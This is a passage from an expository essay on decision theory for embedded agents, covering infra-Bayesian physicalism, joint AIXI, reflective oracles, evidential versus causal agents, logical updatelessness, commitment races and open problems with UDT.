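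- The principle is correct, and we should accept its odd consequences.

The first response may explain human preferences, but it doesn't justify a theory of rational choice that rules those preferences out. The third response makes an ordinary preference depend on doubts about death that many people don't seem to have. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every known solution still required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

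### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* takes up the second response and changes the formalism. It defines a conservative bridge transform, which keeps only the original transform's results in which the physical facts settle as little as possible, then adds whatever the consistency conditions require. The agent can now conclude that a program isn't running, so it can act on a preference for the program not to run. A selfish agent can also care about all its copies, not just the luckiest.

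Under the original transform, narrowing the agent's beliefs never adds new possibilities to the result. This useful property can fail under the revised transform, even in a world with only one possible physical state and one program with two outputs. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the revised transform makes it certain that the world doesn't carry out the program. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform makes it certain that the world does carry out the program, which it had previously ruled out.

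Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. The revised theory has no learning theory yet, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the theory's biggest gap. Kosoy has also said that someone needs to recheck the quantum results under the new definition. Any guarantee that the agent learns well will need further assumptions, such as an uncorrupted memory, and Wigner's measurement can corrupt the friend's memory.

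## Can an agent that keeps learning about itself remain updateless?

The best-known proofs that an agent's beliefs become accurate with experience concern AIXI, which learns about a world that doesn't contain it, so they don't carry over to an agent that also has to learn about itself. Several theorists have tried to put a learner like AIXI inside its world, but most of the resulting agents update on everything they observe. To remain updateless while it learns, an agent also has to decide how to treat the mathematical facts it discovers, including facts about its own program.

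### The ideal learner outside its world

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs, some of them probabilistic, that take its actions as input and output percepts. A program that takes n bits to describe starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less likely at the start. AIXI reweights the programs after every percept and follows the plan with the highest expected reward.

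*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why this kind of learning is attractive. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the learner's expected prediction errors add up to at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long it lives. A weight of 1/1,024 limits the total to 10 bits. The limit holds even if the world changes over time and contains other agents that are learning too. But the truth must be among the learner's hypotheses, a condition known as having a grain of truth.

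AIXI doesn't meet this condition if its environment contains another AIXI. The other agent's choices are harder to compute than anything AIXI's hypotheses can describe, so none of those hypotheses correctly describes how that agent behaves.

An agent made of matter has the opposite problem, because it is weaker than its world. If the laws of physics and the starting conditions are simple, a short program could in principle describe the whole world, including the agent. But to predict anything that depends on its own next act, the agent would have to run this program past the moment of that act. The run would include the agent's present calculation, so the agent would need the result of that calculation to complete it. Any hypothesis the agent can run in time has to leave something out, so it isn't strictly true. By Breuer's theorem, the agent also couldn't tell exactly which state the whole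 world was in.

Adding the missing hypotheses one at a time doesn't help. Suppose two players each have a list of policies the other might follow, and each works out a best response. If player 1's best response isn't on player 2's list, we can add it, but this changes player 2's beliefs. Player 2's best response may then change too, and the new one may be missing from player 1's list. We need lists that already contain the best responses of players who use those lists.

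### What happens if AIXI predicts its own actions

The most direct fix is to have AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this variant joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It assumes that a single program generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and weights programs by how well they predict both.

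Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that repeats the agent's last action, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that amount is 1%, then after n such shortfalls joint AIXI has assigned the whole series of percepts a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The probability that ordinary AIXI assigns to the whole series never falls below a certain positive number.

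In joint AIXI, by contrast, the agent's actions change the programs' weights. A program that predicts those actions well can gain weight even if it predicts percepts badly.

This is a worst-case result. No computer program can generate the troublesome sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never choose it. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI learns well from the actions it takes. They also found a partial remedy. Joint AIXI's probabilities normally add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If we rescale them to add up to 1 at each step, joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether rescaling also works for random environments.

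Joint AIXI learns about itself by trying to infer which program produces its behavior. Its actions are evidence about that program, so it chooses roughly as an evidential decision theorist would.

### Acts as evidence about oneself

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, studied agents whose acts depend partly on facts about themselves that they can't observe. They put these facts in a hidden state s. In one of their examples, s says whether the agent has a parasite that causes unpleasant symptoms and makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent learns about s from its percepts and its past acts. The decision theories differ in what else they count as evidence when they predict the next percept:

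Action-evidential: P(s | history, next act)

Policy-evidential: P(s | history, entire future policy)

Causal: P(s | history)

Suppose the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it may come across a kitten, which it would enjoy petting. A policy-evidential agent notices that it wouldn't pet the kitten, concludes that it probably doesn't have the parasite, and saves the doctor's fee. An action-evidential agent won't treat its response to the kitten as evidence until it meets the kitten, so it goes to the doctor.

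Everitt and colleagues also tried two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. In the other, it can look into the opaque box before choosing.

| | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | Sees doctor, wouldn't pet | Skips doctor, wouldn't pet | Sees doctor, would pet |
| Contract before the prediction | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
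| Chance to look | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Indifferent to looking, takes both |

If the predictor is reliable, the causal agent gets $700,000 with the contract and $1,000 without it. Evidential agents get $1,000,000.

The policy-evidential agent evaluates whole policies, but it isn't updateless, because it has already updated on its history. It avoids looking into the box because it would then take both boxes whatever it saw. A UDT agent can look without harm because it takes one box anyway, as in the version with transparent boxes. The kitten example also shows that evaluating policies isn't enough, since an agent that treats its policies as evidence can mistake a policy of ignoring kittens for a cure for parasites.

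The causal agent has a different weakness, which is that its choices can depend on which uncertainties the modeler puts in the hidden state and which the modeler treats as chance. Treating them all as chance leaves every observable probability the same but makes the causal agent choose exactly as the action-evidential agent does. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for dividing them. They also acknowledge that none of their agents' models fully contains the agent, and that the models leave out logical connections between programs with the same source code.

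### Agents of equal power

Demski and Garrabrant note that with several agents, it no longer makes sense to treat each agent as larger than a world that contains the others. Game theorists avoid the resulting contradictions by letting players choose at random. If one player wants the two players' coins to match and the other wants them to differ, no pair of definite choices is stable. If both toss their coins instead, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own strategy.

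Reflective oracles extend this idea to programs that predict one another. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program and a number q, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than q. The program may consult the same oracle, even about itself. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the definition allows either answer when the probability equals q.

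*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proved that consistent oracles of this kind exist. A version of AIXI that uses one is no more powerful than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds containing other agents like itself. It can also calculate the probabilities of its own actions and does not need to treat them as coming from an adversary.

No ordinary program can answer all the oracle's questions, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that for some reflective oracles, a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can generally tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an advantage over AIXI, which can be approximated this way only if some error is allowed. They see the agent's unlimited computing power as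 a serious limitation of the work, because it means we can't tell how the agent would handle improving itself.

These agents reason about a separate environment, so they don't treat their own actions as evidence about anyone else's. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent confesses, as a causal decision theorist would. An agent can therefore predict its equals accurately without following FDT or UDT.

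### Agents that predict themselves and the world together

Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles but include the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent uses all of these universes to calculate a self-model, which gives the probability of its next action, and to predict what percept would follow each action. It updates on its own actions just as it does on percepts.

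As an illustration, suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma and has these beliefs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 40% | 10% |
| Agent defects | 10% | 40% |

In Meulemans and colleagues' version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability 80%, so cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The agent therefore cooperates. A causal decision theorist would give the other player a 50% chance of cooperating in either case, and so would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

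An agent that prefers simple hypotheses will have beliefs like these before it has any experience. Suppose one player takes 100 bits to describe. Two unrelated players of that kind would take 200 bits, but two copies of the same player might take only 110, because the description only has to add "run this twice". The world with two copies therefore starts with 2⁹⁰ times as much weight as the world with two unrelated players. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior of this kind always links the agent's policy to its environment, and that there is no limit to how strong the link can be.

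They see this as a way to get what FDT aims at without logical counterfactuals. The agent is uncertain which universe it inhabits, and chooses as if its action settled which one. When its prior has a grain of truth, its predictions of itself and of everyone else become accurate. The approach is oddly circular, because changing the agent's prior can change how it behaves, and so change the universe it is trying to learn about.

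The agent is still evidential and not updateless. Once it sees that Omega's coin has landed heads, it gives no weight to universes where it landed tails, so it keeps its $100. It can also treat a gene like Fred's as evidence in the same way it treats a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give each of its actions some probability, to avoid dividing by zero. This stops it from becoming certain of the spurious sentence in the five-and-ten problem, but it can still have harmful beliefs about actions it never takes. For example, it may believe that departing from its usual policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, and so never depart from it and never find out otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy look best. An agent can therefore learn to predict itself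 accurately and still choose badly. It could explore by acting at random, but this can be dangerous.

Two other obstacles to building such an agent are that it isn't computable and that all the agents in a world have to consult the same oracle. The oracle in effect supplies them with a consistent set of predictions worked out in advance, which real agents meeting for the first time wouldn't have.

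### A digit of pi

All these agents learn from their senses, but a real agent also learns by calculating, so it has to decide whether to be updateless about what it calculates. A logically updateless agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had before working out certain mathematical facts, even after it has worked them out.

Suppose Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on the trillionth decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid if it had found the digit to be even, and gives the agent $10,000 if so. Omega must choose the digit's position fairly, perhaps by asking the agent for a large number before explaining the game. The agent hasn't calculated the digit and considers even and odd equally likely.

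| | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that calculates the digit, finds that it is even and updates on this result refuses to pay. A logically updateless agent still pays, because paying was the better policy given its earlier beliefs.

Paying is harder to defend here than with a coin flip, because no possible world has a different trillionth digit of pi. The agent needs a logical counterfactual to interpret the middle column. An agent that plays many rounds with different digits has a simpler reason to pay, since about half the digits will be odd and paying will earn around $4,950 a round on average.

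The advice also depends on when the agent fixes its beliefs. As with the coin, paying is worthwhile only if the agent gives "odd" a probability above 1/101. If it fixes its policy after a calculation that it considers 99.5% reliable, it gives "odd" a probability of 0.5% and expects to lose $49.50 by paying. If it fixes its policy before learning any mathematics, it can't work out the averages in the table.

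One approach is for the agent to calculate for a limited time, choose a policy, and then continue calculating. The policy can specify what to do with later results. Suppose the agent might also be asked on a quiz show whether the digit is even. It can adopt the policy of calculating the digit, giving the right answer on the quiz show, and paying Omega if the digit is even. It then learns the digit but still benefits from having chosen its policy before knowing it. However, it has to foresee both the quiz show and Omega when it chooses the policy.

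### Flexibility and commitment

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that agents usually can't foresee enough for this to work. Letting its choices depend on a new fact could help an agent in some situations and hurt it in others. The agent can't avoid this risk by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

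The game of Chicken shows how learning more before acting can hurt an agent. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both get 2 if they both swerve, and −10 if they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does and then responds sensibly will never crash. But an opponent who knows this will go straight, so the driver who waits swerves and gets 1.

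A driver could instead commit to going straight before finding out anything about the other driver. If she gives the other driver a 90% chance of swerving, her expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7, so she commits. If the other driver reasons the same way, they crash. Thinking longer might have corrected her estimate, but she has a reason not to. Working out what the other driver will do is itself a kind of observation, and it could leave her responding to the other driver's commitment when she could have committed first. Soto and others call this a commitment race.

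The usual reply is that an updateless agent need not avoid information, because it can respond to whatever it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximize expected value under some fixed prior, but he objects that the prior may be bad. An agent that fixed its policy after thinking about the game of Chicken for three seconds must keep acting on what it believed then, and agents with different priors may choose conflicting policies.

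I don't think the reply fully answers this. Both of Soto's drivers do what their earlier selves wanted, and they still crash. But updating has a drawback too, since a driver who always responds sensibly can be exploited. Soto suspects that updateless agents would do worse on average in complex environments, and compares them to gamblers who maximize their expected winnings and go broke. This is an unproven conjecture about which situations are common.

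An agent can update on some facts and not on others, so there are many options between updating on everything and updating on nothing. Soto worked with Demski on a formal version of logical updatelessness that uses logical induction, but it left which facts the agent should update on as a free parameter. FDT doesn't settle this either, because it takes beliefs about how computations affect one another as given and doesn't specify how much thinking should go into them.

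### Dai's doubts about UDT

Dai, who invented UDT, is no longer sure that it is on the right track. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven major problems that, as far as Dai knows, nobody has definitively solved. Two familiar ones are how to define logical counterfactuals and how to make logical updatelessness work when commitment races can take place in thought.

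Two more concern what an agent values. Many people care especially about themselves, but UDT ranks whole histories and leaves this out. Dai also asks whether UDT is right to replace questions about which copy one is with questions about how much one cares about each copy, as it does for Freya, and if so, where those preferences come from.

Other agents cause further trouble. Dai considers a population of mostly UDT followers, with a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. They play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. With the payoffs above and 10% causal theorists, a UDT follower who cooperates averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while a causal theorist, who defects, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT followers still do better than the 1 each they would get if everyone defected, but a causal theorist in this population has no reason to become a UDT follower. More generally,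 Dai thinks that game theory is more confusing for UDT followers than for causal theorists.

The last problem is that UDT assumes an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so the agent can treat correlations between its decisions and those of other agents as mathematical problems. Humans don't have such strings, and it is unclear how they should reason about these correlations.

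Defenders of UDT can reply that agents who update face many of the same problems. Suppose the outcome of a situation is C(A(O)), where O is the process that produces the observation, A is the agent, and C turns the agent's output into an outcome. An agent that updates on its observation no longer has to consider what else O might have produced. But C may still contain other copies of the agent, such as a simulation that someone will run tomorrow. The agent still has to know how its output relates to theirs, which requires logical counterfactuals or something that serves the same purpose.

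Selfish values also cause problems for agents that update. Before entering the copying machine, Freya may want her two copies to help each other. Once they exist, each cares only about herself, so Freya would have given something up to bind them in advance. The causal theorists in Dai's population do well partly because there are few of them. A small group of any kind can gain by defecting against a large group that cooperates, provided nobody can tell the two groups apart. If the proportions were reversed, a few followers of UDT would gain no such advantage, because the causal theorists would defect against everyone.

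This defense works best for logical counterfactuals. It doesn't help with the choice of a prior, which matters more for an agent that never updates.

### Reading one's own program

An embedded agent that doesn't already know its own code has to find it by measurement. The agent learns which text its memory contains, which it could learn only by observation, and can then work out mathematical facts about what a program with that text does. An agent that is updateless about observations but not about calculations will treat these two kinds of information differently, even though both come from the same measurement.

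Suppose Omega counts the ones in the binary text of a robot's program. If the count is even, Omega asks the robot for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the robot $10,000, provided the robot would have paid the $100 after finding an even count. The robot reads its program, counts the ones, and gets an even number.

| What the robot treats as already known when it chooses its policy | Chance of an odd count | Average gain from paying |
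|---|---|---|
| Neither the text nor the count | 50% | $4,950 |
| The text but not the count | 50% | $4,950 |
| Both the text and the count | 0% | −$100 |

If UDT's prior contains the robot's source code and everything that follows from it, the robot refuses to pay. If the prior leaves out either the code or what follows from it, the robot pays. The physical measurement is the same in every case.

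The top row raises a further difficulty, because a robot whose program has an odd count has a different program from one whose count is even. If the programs differ only in a serial number that has no effect on decisions, both robots use the same function to decide, and a single policy covers them. If they differ in the part that decides whether to pay, the robot can't assume that its own choice settles what the other would do. It has to know which parts of its program could have been different without making it a different agent, and it can't learn that from the reading alone.

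A reading can also reveal the robot's choice. If the robot works out from the text that it will refuse, it can no longer ask what is likely to happen given that it pays. The same difficulty arises in the five-and-ten problem. Everitt and colleagues' agents avoid it because their models give each of their possible actions some probability, even though their policies are deterministic. Meulemans and colleagues' agents likewise learn to predict themselves without ever becoming certain. To avoid the difficulty, both kinds of agent must remain less than certain of even a complete and correct reading of their own program.

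A robot that follows UDT can instead choose its policy before it works out what its program will do, and include in that policy how to respond to later readings. It can then learn its serial number, the state of its memory, or even the choice it is about to make, without choosing a new policy. But it must still be able to tell what it believed before the reading. If it keeps those beliefs in memory, they are part of what it reads, and a fault in that memory can change both the policy and the robot's evidence of what the policy was.
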